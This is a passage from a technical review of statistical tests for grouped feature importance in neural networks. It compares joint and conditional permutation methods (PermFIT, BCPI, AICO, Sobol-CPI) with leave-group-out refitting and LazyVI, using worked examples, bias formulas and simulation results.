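The fitted weight on $x_2$ is 0.08 too small, and $x_1$ partly makes up for this. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error from 1.0036 to 1.0164. But a model that left out $x_1$ and gave $x_2$ its correct weight would have an error of 1, so $x_1$ is not needed for the best prediction.

More test data does not help, because the importance stays at 0.0128 while its standard error shrinks. The standard deviation of $d$ is about 0.28, which gives the following chances that PermFIT's p-value falls below 5%:

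| Test observations | Average $z$ | Chance of declaring $x_1$ relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 99.8% |

The same calculation works for an irrelevant group in a linear model. If $w_{-S}$ are the true weights of the other inputs and hats mark fitted weights, the importance tends to

$$2\,\hat w_S^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_S, X_{-S})\,(w_{-S} - \hat w_{-S})$$

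as the test set grows. This is zero if the group is uncorrelated with the other inputs, or if the other inputs have exactly the right weights. It can also be negative, which makes false positives rarer. But least squares tends to make errors that compensate for each other, as in the example, so on average the importance is positive. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variance 1, it averages about $3.6/n$ over training sets of size $n$, so a value of 0.0128 is typical of about 280 training observations.

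Mi and colleagues are therefore right that the importance of an irrelevant input disappears as the training data grow. Chamma and colleagues object that it does not disappear for a fixed training set, however large the test set. The p-value depends on the ratio of the importance to its standard error. More training data also shrinks the standard error, because it shrinks the fitted weight on $x_1$. If the training and test sets grow in proportion, the importance and its standard error both shrink like $1/n$, and their ratio does not settle around zero.

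In a large-sample calculation for a least-squares model trained on four fifths of the data, the type-I error rate for $x_1$ is about 10% instead of 5%, however much data there is. For a group of ten such variables, each correlated at 0.8 with a different input outside the group, the rate is about a third, because the average importance is ten times as large but the standard error is only about three times as large. Joint shuffling can therefore be less reliable for large groups than for single variables.

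No such formula exists for a neural network, but the same substitution can occur, and shuffling produces too many false positives in simulations. One fix is to shuffle only the part of the group that the other inputs cannot predict.

### Impossible combinations of inputs

Flexible models have a further problem, which *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) attributes to extrapolation. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant. The training data contain no pregnant men, so training hasn't constrained the model's predictions for them.

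To show the effect, they simulated an outcome that equals $x_1$ plus a little noise, with an irrelevant $x_2$ whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.9. The data lie along a diagonal, and shuffling moves many points into the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other low. A decision tree's prediction in such a corner averages training outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other, so changing only the irrelevant $x_2$ can change the prediction a lot. Neural networks behaved differently, with predictions in the empty corners varying widely across 100 networks.

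In a larger simulation with ten inputs, Hooker and Mentch gave five of them a true slope of 1 and made two of these five strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a slope of 1.2. Linear models ranked all the inputs correctly.

However, a correct ranking does not imply a valid test. Hooker and Mentch computed importance on the training data. For a linear model, importance computed this way is on average twice the squared fitted slope times the input's variance. It is positive for practically every irrelevant input, because fitted slopes are almost never exactly zero.

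Shuffling the variables in a group together avoids some impossible combinations. If sex and pregnancy are in the same group, they move together and no pregnant men appear. But if age is outside the group, the shuffled data may contain pregnant eighty-year-olds. Grouping prevents extrapolation only to the extent that strongly dependent variables are in the same group.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that analysts should stop using unrestricted shuffling. In one example, they trained a linear regression with interaction terms on house values in Boston. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model did far worse than predicting the average value for every house. When they shuffled only the part of this input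 that the other inputs could not predict, the error rose by only 0.72.

For a neural network on the same data, the estimated importance of highway access was about 300% higher with unrestricted shuffling than with restricted shuffling, but the most important inputs stayed the same. The random forest was much less affected, perhaps because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and so cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes.

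Extrapolation explains only part of the difference between restricted and unrestricted shuffling, because the two measure different things. In a test case with a known function and a correlation of 0.9, an input's importance is 0.033 under restricted shuffling and 0.167 under unrestricted shuffling of the true function's inputs, which involves no extrapolation error. Restricted methods can also give different results from each other. On the Boston data, one gave the zoning variable an importance of 0.72, while an alternative that Borgonovo and colleagues tried gave 54.

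### A valid question about the fitted model

These objections concern conclusions about the population. The importance of 0.0128 in the earlier example correctly describes the fitted model, because that model does predict worse when $x_1$ comes from another observation. A hospital, for example, may want to know how much less accurate its network would be if a laboratory mixed up different patients' liver samples. Shuffling imitates this accident exactly, including any impossible combinations it would produce.

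PermFIT defines importance for the true function, and this importance is zero only if that function ignores the input. *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers* (2025) therefore interprets a score of zero as no contribution given the other inputs. But the analyst computes the score from a fitted network, so a small p-value establishes only that this network predicts better with the group's real values than with shuffled ones, and it should not be treated as evidence about the disease.

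### Masking instead of shuffling

A newer test, *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026), directly addresses whether an input matters to the fitted model. The test replaces the input with a fixed reference value, usually its average in the training data, and computes the change in loss for each test observation. The null hypothesis is that the median change is zero or negative, meaning that masking the input does not make the prediction worse for most observations.

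The p-value is calculated from the number of test observations that show a rise. If the median change is exactly zero, each observation is equally likely to show a rise or a fall. With 100 observations, the probability of 60 or more rises is then 2.8%, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Because counts are whole numbers, no fixed cut-off gives exactly 5%. The probability is 4.4% for 59 or more rises and 6.7% for 58 or more. To reach exactly 5%, AICO also rejects at random in about a quarter of the cases with exactly 58 rises.

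The resulting test is exact for any model and sample size. It requires only that the test observations are independent and that the changes in loss have a continuous distribution with a unique median. PermFIT instead relies on a normal approximation.

But the test is exact only for the hypothesis about the fitted model. In the example with $\hat f(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.92x_2$, replacing the irrelevant $x_1$ with its average of 0 raises the loss for about 50.4% of observations. Giesecke and colleagues used 500,000 test observations in their simulations, and with that many, AICO would almost certainly declare $x_1$ significant. Their simulations produced no such false positives in ten runs, but they used a million training observations, which should leave very little weight on irrelevant inputs.

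A test based on the median can also miss a relevant input. If a blood marker greatly improves the prediction for 20% of patients and slightly worsens it for the rest, the median improvement is negative and AICO will not detect the marker, even if masking it doubles the average loss.

Giesecke and colleagues state that the method also applies to sets of inputs, although their main simulations test inputs one at a time. The analyst masks every variable in the group and counts the rises as before. The p-value remains exact because the argument does not depend on how many variables are masked. The model may still have to extrapolate, as they acknowledge, and they suggest choosing reference values from similar observations. Their default for yes/no inputs needs particular care because it replaces each value with its opposite. Masking pregnancy, for example, would record every man in the test data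 as pregnant.

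## What theory says about shuffling only what the other variables cannot predict

Conditional shuffling preserves the group's relationship with the other inputs, which joint shuffling breaks. For example, a patient's liver markers can be partly predicted from age, weight and the rest of the blood test. The analyst keeps this predictable part and shuffles only the remainder between patients.

### The algorithm

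Chamma and colleagues call their version for groups block-based conditional permutation importance (BCPI). It works as follows:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep the rest for testing.
2. Train a random forest to predict all the variables in the group from the inputs outside it. Write $\hat X_{S,i}$ for its prediction for test observation $i$.
3. Compute the residuals $e_i = X_{S,i} - \hat X_{S,i}$. Each observation has a row of residuals, one for each variable in the group.
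4. Shuffle these rows among the observations, keeping each row intact, and add them to the predictions. If observation $i$ receives the residuals of observation $k$, its rebuilt group is $\hat X_{S,i} + e_k$.
5. Run the network on the rebuilt data and compute each observation's change in loss. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times and average the changes to get $d_i$.
6. Compute a p-value from the $d_i$ as in PermFIT.

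Suppose the forest predicts values of 30 and 50 for patient 7's two liver markers, and patient 52's markers are 12 and 9 above their own predictions. If patient 7 receives patient 52's residuals, the rebuilt markers are 42 and 59. Moving both residuals together preserves their correlation.

By default, Chamma and colleagues use cross-fitting with two folds. Their pseudo-code divides the average $d_i$ by the standard deviation of the $d_i$, whereas PermFIT divides it by the standard error of the average. Anyone programming the test from the pseudo-code should therefore multiply the standard deviation by the missing factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Researchers disagree about whether the normal distribution is right for an irrelevant group, because the standard error then shrinks towards zero along with the estimate.

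The earlier linear example shows the benefit. Only $x_2$ mattered, but the fitted function was $0.1x_1 + 0.92x_2$, and joint shuffling gave $x_1$ an importance of 0.0128. The best prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. If the analyst shuffles only the residual $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ and adds it back to $0.8x_2$, the rebuilt $x_1$ still has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$. Its importance is exactly zero because it makes up for the low weight on $x_2$ as well as the real $x_1$ did.

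### Why a simple model may be enough for the group

BCPI needs an extra model for every group, but not an extra network. This saves computation if the inputs are easier to predict from each other than the outcome is. HiDimStat's *Conditional Feature Importance*, a page in a Python package's manual, gives genetics as an example. Predicting a disease from genetic variants is hard, but the correlations between variants follow known patterns along the genome. The package's default models are even simpler than a forest. HiDimStat's *CFI* lists ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) for continuous inputs and logistic regression for categorical ones, with 50 shuffles by default.

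In an earlier version for single variables, Chamma and colleagues train the forest on the test data, the same data whose residuals they shuffle. A forest with deep trees can overfit these data, which makes the residuals too small. If overfitting halves each residual, the rebuilt values move only half as far from the real ones, and in a linear model the importance of a relevant group falls to a quarter of its proper size. The test is then less likely to detect that group. Chamma and colleagues report that tuning the forest, for example by adjusting the depth of its trees, was enough to give well-calibrated p-values.

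### When residuals can be exchanged

Giving one patient another's residual makes sense only if the residual could equally well have occurred in either patient. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, state this condition for a single input and call it additive innovation. For a group, it reads

$$X_S = \nu(X_{-S}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ independent of } X_{-S}, \quad E[\varepsilon] = 0.$$

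Here $\nu$ is the average of the group given the other inputs. The condition allows the other inputs to shift this average, but not to change the spread or shape of the distribution around it. Jointly normal inputs satisfy the condition. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that when it holds, the distribution of the rebuilt data approaches the correct one as the forest's predictions approach $\nu$. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most twice the forest's root-mean-square error.

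Yes/no variables violate the condition. Suppose 5% of the women in a dataset are pregnant and the forest predicts pregnancy from sex. It predicts 0.05 for women and 0 for men, so a pregnant woman has a residual of 0.95. If a man receives this residual, his rebuilt value for pregnancy is 0.95, the kind of impossible combination that conditional shuffling was supposed to prevent. In their paper on Semi-knockoffs, Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of each category with logistic regression instead. The analyst can then draw a new category from these probabilities.

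Continuous variables can violate this assumption too. Borgonovo and colleagues generate two variables, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.95 built from a pair of correlated normal variables (a Gaussian copula). The standard deviation of $x_1$ is about 0.12 when $x_2$ is 0.5, but less than 0.02 when $x_2$ is 0.99, because $x_1$ cannot exceed 1. Shuffling can take a residual of 0.1, which is ordinary in the middle of the range, and add it to a prediction of 0.98, giving 1.08, a value $x_1$ cannot take.

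To fix this, they convert every input to a normal scale by its rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back. The rebuilt values then cannot fall outside the observed range. If the inputs have a Gaussian copula and the regression on the normal scale is correct, the rebuilt data have exactly the right distribution. However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues say such methods perform poorly in practice because the correlations are hard to estimate.

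A violation can also lead to false positives. Let $x_2$ and $z$ be independent standard normal variables, and let $x_1 = x_2 z$. The outcome is $y = x_2^2 + \text{noise}$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant once $x_2$ is known. Suppose the fitted function is $0.9x_2^2 + 0.1x_1^2$. The spread of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, but its average given $x_2$ is always 0, so even a perfect regression of $x_1$ on $x_2$ predicts 0. The residual is then $x_1$ itself, and conditional shuffling is the same as joint shuffling. It gives $x_1$ an importance of 0.04, although drawing $x_1$ from its correct distribution given $x_2$ would give 0.

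### Sampling within the leaves of a forest

Chamma and colleagues also offer a version without residuals. The analyst trains a random forest to predict the group from the other inputs. Each decision tree in the forest sorts observations into leaves, the end points of its branches, so that observations in the same leaf have similar values of the inputs used for the splits. The analyst then replaces each observation's group with values drawn from the same leaf. These values come from real observations, so pregnancy remains 0 or 1, and if the tree has split on sex, no man is assigned a pregnancy.

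But this works only as well as the leaves separate the observations. The forest chooses splits that improve its prediction of the group's average, and in the example with $x_1 = x_2 z$, splitting on $x_2$ does not improve that prediction. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes another problem, for shuffling within bins of the other inputs. When there are many other inputs, the bins must be large to contain enough observations, and shuffling within a large bin can still force the model to extrapolate. The same problem arises with leaves. If the leaves are very small instead, an observation may get back its own value, or one close to it, and a relevant group will look less important than it is.

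### Internal stacking

A group may contain hundreds of variables, and the forest then has to predict hundreds of values. To reduce this work, Chamma and colleagues add a linear layer at the start of the network, which they call internal stacking. For group $k$ it computes

$$X'_k = X_{S_k} U_k,$$

where $U_k$ is a matrix of weights with one row for each variable in the group and one column for each summary. With a single column, the layer reduces the whole group to one weighted sum. Training sets these weights together with all the others in the network. In ordinary stacking, by contrast, the analyst trains a separate model for each group and then another model to combine their predictions.

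The analyst applies conditional shuffling to the summaries instead of the original variables. With ten groups of 100 variables and one summary per group, the forest predicts one number from nine others instead of 100 numbers from 900. In the simulations by Chamma and colleagues, using summaries roughly halved the computing time and barely changed which groups the test detected.

Internal stacking also changes the question being tested, because the forest now predicts from only the summaries of the other groups. Suppose the outcome is the product of two variables in group B, and group A contains a noisy copy of this product. Group A adds nothing once both variables in B are known. But a single weighted sum of the two variables cannot represent their product, so the network will rely on A. The forest cannot predict A well from B's summary either, so conditional shuffling removes most of the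 information in A, the loss rises, and the test wrongly finds A relevant. Using more summaries per group would make this error less likely but would require more computation.

### Double robustness

The forest's predictions are never perfect, so it matters how errors in them affect the result. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the estimated importance of an irrelevant input tends to zero if at least one of these conditions holds:

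- The conditional sampler is accurate, meaning that the distribution of the rebuilt values approaches the true distribution given the other inputs. The network may then be poor, although the proof requires it to be continuous and the loss to be bounded.
- The network stops responding to the irrelevant input as the training data grow. The sampler may then be poor.

They call this property double robustness. An accurate sampler is enough because an irrelevant group is independent of the outcome given the other inputs. Redrawing the group from its distribution given those inputs therefore leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged, so any prediction function, even a bad one, has the same expected loss on the redrawn data as on the real data.

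The condition on the network requires more than accuracy. The earlier model with the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ predicted well but still responded to two irrelevant inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues checked the condition by adding an artificial irrelevant input to real datasets. In most types of model this input had no importance, even under joint shuffling, but in neural networks it had some when it was highly correlated with the real inputs. For networks, it is therefore probably safer to rely on the sampler being accurate than on the network meeting its condition.

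A valid p-value requires the importance to tend to zero faster than its standard error, not just to tend to zero. Joint shuffling is conditional shuffling with a sampler that predicts nothing, so the theorem covers it whenever the network learns to ignore the irrelevant input. Yet its type-I error rate in the linear example was about 10%, because the importance shrank no faster than its standard error.

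### How fast the bias disappears

For squared error and additive noise, Reyero Lobo and colleagues derive the expected importance of an irrelevant input for a given trained model. Let $f_0$ be the best prediction function, $\hat f$ the fitted one, $\tilde X$ the inputs with the irrelevant input drawn from its correct distribution, and $\tilde X'$ the inputs as the imperfect sampler rebuilds them. The expected importance is

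$$E\big[D^2 + 2\,(f_0(\tilde X) - \hat f(\tilde X))\,D\big], \qquad D = \hat f(\tilde X) - \hat f(\tilde X').$$

Both terms contain $D$, the change in the prediction caused by the sampler's error. $D$ is small if the sampler is accurate or if the model hardly responds to the input. The bias of leave-group-out refitting has no such common factor. It is the excess error of the reduced model minus that of the full model, and these errors need not be equal because the two models are trained separately.

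In the linear example, suppose the sampler predicts $x_1$ as $g x_2$ instead of the correct $0.8x_2$. The importance of $x_1$ is then $2 \times 0.1^2 \times (0.8 - g)^2$:

| Sampler's weight $g$ on $x_2$ | Importance of the irrelevant $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (joint shuffling) | 0.0128 |
| 0.4 | 0.0032 |
| 0.7 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0 |

The importance is a product of two squared errors, one in the model's weight on $x_1$ and one in the sampler. Each squared error shrinks like $1/n$ as the training set size $n$ grows, so their product shrinks like $1/n^2$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this rate for the average bias under four assumptions: the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise, the inputs are jointly normal, the model and the sampler are both linear regressions, and the two are trained on separate samples. Under the same assumptions about the data, the average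 bias of refitting shrinks only like $1/n$.

With 20 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 training observations for each regression, I get an average bias of about 0.00004 for conditional shuffling and −0.001 for refitting.

The refitting figure is negative because the full model has one more weight to estimate and so predicts slightly worse. This by itself makes false positives rarer.

In any single analysis, the bias of conditional shuffling also includes a term of order $n^{-3/2}$, which is larger than $1/n^2$. This term can be positive or negative, and it averages to zero because the sampler and the model are trained on separate samples, which makes their errors independent. It still shrinks faster than the standard error, which falls like $1/n$ when the training and test sets grow together. No comparable rate is known for neural networks.

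### From single variables to groups

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove all these results for one input at a time. For groups, Chamma and colleagues prove that the importance of an irrelevant group tends to zero and argue that the test statistic becomes standard normal. Their proof requires the network's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. It also assumes that the shuffled values come from the correct conditional distribution, so it does not cover errors made by the forest.

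Much of the single-variable theory should also apply to groups, since the argument for an accurate sampler does not depend on how many variables are redrawn. Extending the linear calculation to a group of $r$ variables among $p$ inputs, with a noise variance of 1, gives an average bias of roughly $2r(p-r)/n^2$ for conditional shuffling and $-r/n$ for refitting. With 100 inputs outside the group and 1,000 training observations, the bias of conditional shuffling is therefore about a fifth as large in magnitude as that of refitting.

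Additive innovation is harder to satisfy for a group, because the group's residuals must be jointly independent of the other inputs. Suppose two liver markers have the same averages and spreads in men and women, but rise together in men and move in opposite directions in women. Each marker's residual is independent of sex, but the pair is not. Shuffling the rows of residuals would therefore give some men a combination of marker values typical only of women.

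### Why the result is twice the leave-out importance

Under squared error, conditional shuffling of a relevant group estimates twice the group's leave-out importance. To see why, consider patients with the same values of the other inputs. The best predictions $f_0(X)$ for these patients still vary, with variance $v$, because their liver markers differ.

If the analyst withholds the markers, the best prediction for all these patients is the average of $f_0(X)$, and the expected squared error rises by $v$. If the analyst instead redraws the markers, the network's prediction is another draw from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is $2v$, so the error rises by twice as much. Averaged over all values of the other inputs, this increase is $2\psi_S$, with $\psi_S$ in units of squared error. The argument works for groups of any size.

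In the earlier example, $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.95. The residual of $x_1$ after prediction from $x_2$ has a variance of 0.0975, so conditional shuffling of $x_1$ raises the squared error by $2 \times 0.0975 = 0.195$. The model has no other inputs from which to predict the pair, so conditional shuffling of the pair is the same as joint shuffling and raises the squared error by $2 \times 3.9 = 7.8$. Because the outcome's variance is 4.9, an analyst who took 7.8 for the leave-out importance would conclude that withholding the pair lowers R-squared by 159 percentage points, when the correct figure is 80.

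A theorem in the 2021 version of Hooker and Mentch's paper wrongly equated conditional shuffling with refitting, and *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (Wang, Zhou and Hooker, 2024) repeats the claim. Reyero Lobo and colleagues correct it, and Borgonovo and colleagues independently derive the factor of two between the two quantities for a model that predicts perfectly. The p-value is unaffected, because halving the estimate also halves its standard error. The two quantities are zero in the same cases, so conditional shuffling under squared error, like refitting, cannot detect a group that changes only the spread of the outcome.

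### Sobol-CPI

To estimate the leave-out importance itself, Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose Sobol-CPI, named after the total Sobol index, another term for leave-out importance. The analyst rebuilds the group $n_{cal}$ times for each observation, averages the network's predictions, and computes the loss of this average prediction. Averaging reduces the variance of the redrawn prediction from $v$ to $v/n_{cal}$, so the squared error rises by

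$$v + \frac{v}{n_{cal}} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{n_{cal}}\Big)v.$$

Dividing the result by $1 + 1/n_{cal}$ removes the excess. In the example with two variables, the values before and after this correction are:

| $n_{cal}$ | Factor | $x_1$ before correction | Pair before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.195 | 7.8 | 0.0975 and 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.107 | 4.29 | 0.0975 and 3.9 |
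| 100 | 1.01 | 0.098 | 3.94 | 0.0975 and 3.9 |

BCPI averages the losses from its repeated shuffles, not the predictions, so its result still tends to twice the leave-out importance however many shuffles the analyst uses.

When $n_{cal}$ is large, the average prediction over the draws comes close to the best prediction without the group. Small errors around a best prediction hardly change the loss, so the estimate for a relevant group is more precise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this estimate reaches the best possible precision in large samples if $n_{cal}$ grows with the data, additive innovation holds, and both the network and the sampler learn fast enough. With a single draw, the estimate for a relevant input is less precise, but irrelevant inputs get values closer to zero. An analyst who only wants to test a group would therefore choose $n_{cal} = 1$, which gives the ordinary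 conditional shuffling estimate divided by two.

The correction factor applies only to squared error. Classification accuracy has no simple factor to divide by, so the analyst instead averages the predicted probabilities over the draws and then picks the more probable class.

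## What theory says about refitting the model without the group

Leave-group-out refitting trains a second network without the group and compares the two networks' errors on new data, whereas shuffling keeps the same network and changes the data. Refitting needs no conditional sampler, so it makes no assumption about how the group depends on the other inputs. But it takes much more training, and the two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to the group.

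### The algorithm and its cost

With cross-fitting, the procedure for one group is as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into $J$ folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train the full model on the rest.
3. Delete the group's columns and train the reduced model on the same observations.
4. For each observation $i$ in the fold set aside, compute $d_i$, the reduced model's loss minus the full model's loss.
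5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other folds. The average of all the $d_i$ is the estimated importance, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is its standard error.

The same full models can be used for every group, but each group needs its own reduced models. Testing $K$ groups with $J$ folds therefore takes $J(K+1)$ fits. With 50 groups and five folds, that is 255 networks, or 2,550 if the analyst averages ten training runs of each to reduce training noise. Conditional shuffling would take five networks and 250 models of the groups, which need much less compute to fit.

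Because the standard error in step 5 vanishes for an irrelevant group, a p-value needs a modified procedure.

### Two fitted models or the whole population

Researchers have used refitting to answer two different questions. One concerns the difference in error between two particular fitted models, which Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) study in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. They split the data once, train the full and the reduced model on one half, and compute how much larger the reduced model's absolute error is for each observation in the other half. They use these differences to infer the mean or median difference over new observations, with both models held fixed. They call the method LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", and the version for groups is known as LOGO.

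The test for the mean uses a normal approximation. The test for the median is either the sign test, which counts rises, as AICO does, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. Both median tests are valid in samples of any size, but the Wilcoxon test requires the differences to have a symmetric distribution. An analyst who tests several inputs should divide the significance level by the number of inputs tested.

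Williamson and colleagues instead use the two models to estimate the leave-out importance $\psi_S$, a property of the population. This is harder, because the estimate is accurate only if both models' predictions are close to the best possible.

The two targets can differ noticeably. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) simulates a yes/no outcome that depends on two of 60 inputs through a logistic curve. Withholding one of these two inputs raises the lowest achievable squared error by 0.071, which is the value that describes the population. The rise is only about 0.057 for a linear regression, which cannot represent the curve, so this value is correct for that model but does not describe the population.

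*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, adds a target between these two: how much a learning algorithm gains from the group on average, over many training sets of a given size. The package estimates this by refitting on repeated random splits, and it widens the standard error because the splits share observations. According to the paper, nobody has specifically studied this correction for LOCO.

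### Why small errors in the networks matter little

Estimates built on flexible learners usually need a bias correction, because errors in the learner carry over into the estimate. Williamson and colleagues show that the plain difference in performance does not need one when the importance is positive. The best prediction function maximizes performance, so small errors in estimating that function hardly change its performance.

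Suppose all of a network's predictions are 0.1 higher than the best predictions. An estimate of the average prediction is then wrong by 0.1, but the expected squared error rises by only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. In general,

$$E[(Y - \hat f(X))^2] = E[(Y - f_0(X))^2] + E[(\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2],$$

so the network's error enters only squared. The same holds for the reduced model, which approximates the best function that does not use the group.

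Let $V_n$ be performance measured on the data and $V$ performance in the population. The error in the full model's estimated performance has three parts:

$$V_n(\hat f) - V(f_0) = [V_n(f_0) - V(f_0)] + [V(\hat f) - V(f_0)] + \text{remainder}.$$

The first bracket is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if the analyst knew the best function. It shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and is approximately normal. The second is the performance lost because the network is imperfect. It becomes negligible if it shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Because it is proportional to the square of the network's root-mean-square error, this requires that error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. If both models achieve this and the remainder is also negligible, the estimate is approximately normal, and no other estimator that makes as few assumptions about the shape of $f_0$ is more precise in large samples.

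Classification accuracy needs stronger conditions. The estimated probability must be within $\epsilon$ of the true one for every patient, not just on average, and few patients can have a true risk close to 50%. The network can then give the wrong answer only for patients whose true risk is within $\epsilon$ of 50%. Each of these mistakes reduces accuracy only slightly, because either answer is nearly as good as the other, so the total loss in accuracy is again proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

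### What cross-fitting removes

The remainder in the formula is a problem when the same observations are used for both training and evaluation. At the extreme, a network that memorises its training data has zero training error with or without the group, so every group would appear to have zero importance. Without cross-fitting, the theory requires a limit on the complexity of the functions a learner can produce, which excludes such networks. Williamson and colleagues point out that flexible learners are prone to violate this condition.

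Cross-fitting makes the limit on complexity unnecessary, because each model is fixed before the analyst evaluates it on the held-out fold. The required rate of $n^{-1/4}$ still applies, and a network that converges more slowly biases the result.

### Whether networks learn fast enough

The generalised covariance measure requires a similar rate, but a very accurate regression can make up for a poor one. Refitting requires the full and the reduced model to each meet the rate. With twenty inputs and no simplifying structure, the true function again needs about ten derivatives.

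Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, derive a condition for deep networks with yes/no outcomes. Their bound on the root-mean-square error is proportional to $\sqrt{W/n}$ times a logarithmic factor, where $W$ is the number of weights. The error shrinks fast enough if $W$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. Some values show how restrictive this is:

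| Observations $n$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 72 |

A small network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has about 600 weights, and $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ reaches 600 only when $n$ exceeds 100 million. The condition concerns growth rates and leaves out constants, so these numbers are not literal limits, and networks may learn much faster than the bound guarantees. But the bound also assumes that training finds the best weights and that a network of the chosen size can represent the true function, which is harder with few weights. Theory therefore gives little assurance that networks of ordinary size reach the required rate.

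### Why the errors of two networks need not cancel

The bias of refitting is the reduced model's excess error minus the full model's, and the two need not cancel. For squared error, Zhao and Williamson give an exact formula. Let $\theta_S$ be the true difference in expected squared error between the two fitted models. Then

$$\theta_S - \psi_S = E\big[(\hat f_{-S}(X) - f_{0,-S}(X))^2\big] - E\big[(\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2\big].$$

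The right-hand side is zero only if both models are equally far from their own best functions. In the earlier example, two training runs had squared errors of 1.000 and 1.004. If the run with the larger error were the reduced model, an irrelevant group would have an importance of 0.004.

Refitting can also underestimate importance. In Zhao and Williamson's simulation with the logistic curve and 1,000 observations, refitting random forests gave an average importance of 0.059, when the true value was 0.071. By the formula, the full forests must have been further from their best function than the reduced forests were from theirs. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance in only 57.5% of the datasets, compared with 88% for logistic regression, which has the correct form here.

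### A tiny p-value for two irrelevant inputs

An example in the paper by Burk and colleagues shows how misleading the result can be. They simulated 5,000 observations with four normal inputs and applied LOCO to a random forest, using the Wilcoxon test and adjusting the p-values for four tests:

| Input | Reported importance | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.753 | $8 \times 10^{-243}$ |
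| $x_2$ | 0.00229 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| $x_3$ | 0.498 | $4 \times 10^{-224}$ |
| $x_4$ | 0.00409 | $2 \times 10^{-33}$ |

All four inputs are highly significant, but the outcome is $y = 2x_1 + x_3 + \text{noise}$, which does not involve $x_2$ or $x_4$. The input $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ and adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. The input $x_4$ is unrelated to everything else, yet its p-value is even smaller, so correlation cannot be the main reason that irrelevant inputs are significant.

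These results may well be correct for the two fitted forests, since the forest without $x_4$ probably does predict slightly worse, but both are false positives about the population. A likely cause is the software's default number of randomly selected inputs to consider at each split, which is the square root of the number of inputs, rounded down. The full forest considers two of its four inputs and the reduced forest only one of its three, so deleting any input, relevant or not, changes the learning algorithm.

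The choice of test may also contribute. If the inputs have variance 1, withholding $x_1$ should raise the average squared error by $4 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 1.44$, about twice the reported 0.753, so the reported values are probably medians of the loss differences. Differences between squared errors are often skewed, which violates the symmetry that the Wilcoxon test requires.

Deleting 200 inputs from a neural network removes 200 weights per hidden unit from the first layer, and may change the best learning rate, penalty and stopping time. Tuning the full and reduced networks separately should help, but it does not guarantee that their errors will be equal.

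Lei and colleagues had better results in an example with 200 observations and 500 inputs. The lasso, a linear regression that sets many slopes to zero, selected all five relevant inputs and twelve irrelevant ones. The confidence intervals for those twelve lay around zero. But with only 100 test observations, a difference of a few thousandths would have been hard to detect.

### LazyVI: correcting the network instead of retraining it

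Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, avoid most of the training. Their method, LazyVI, replaces the second training run with a linear regression:

1. Train the full network once. Call its weights $\theta$.
2. In the training data, replace every variable in the group with its average. Compute the network's remaining errors $e_i$ on these altered data.
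3. For each observation, compute the gradient $g_i$, which lists how much the prediction would change per unit change in each weight.
4. Find the change in weights $\omega$ that best explains the remaining errors, with a penalty on large changes:

$$\min_\omega \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (e_i - \omega^\top g_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$

5. Use the network with weights $\theta + \omega$ as the reduced model, and compare its loss with the full network's loss on test data.

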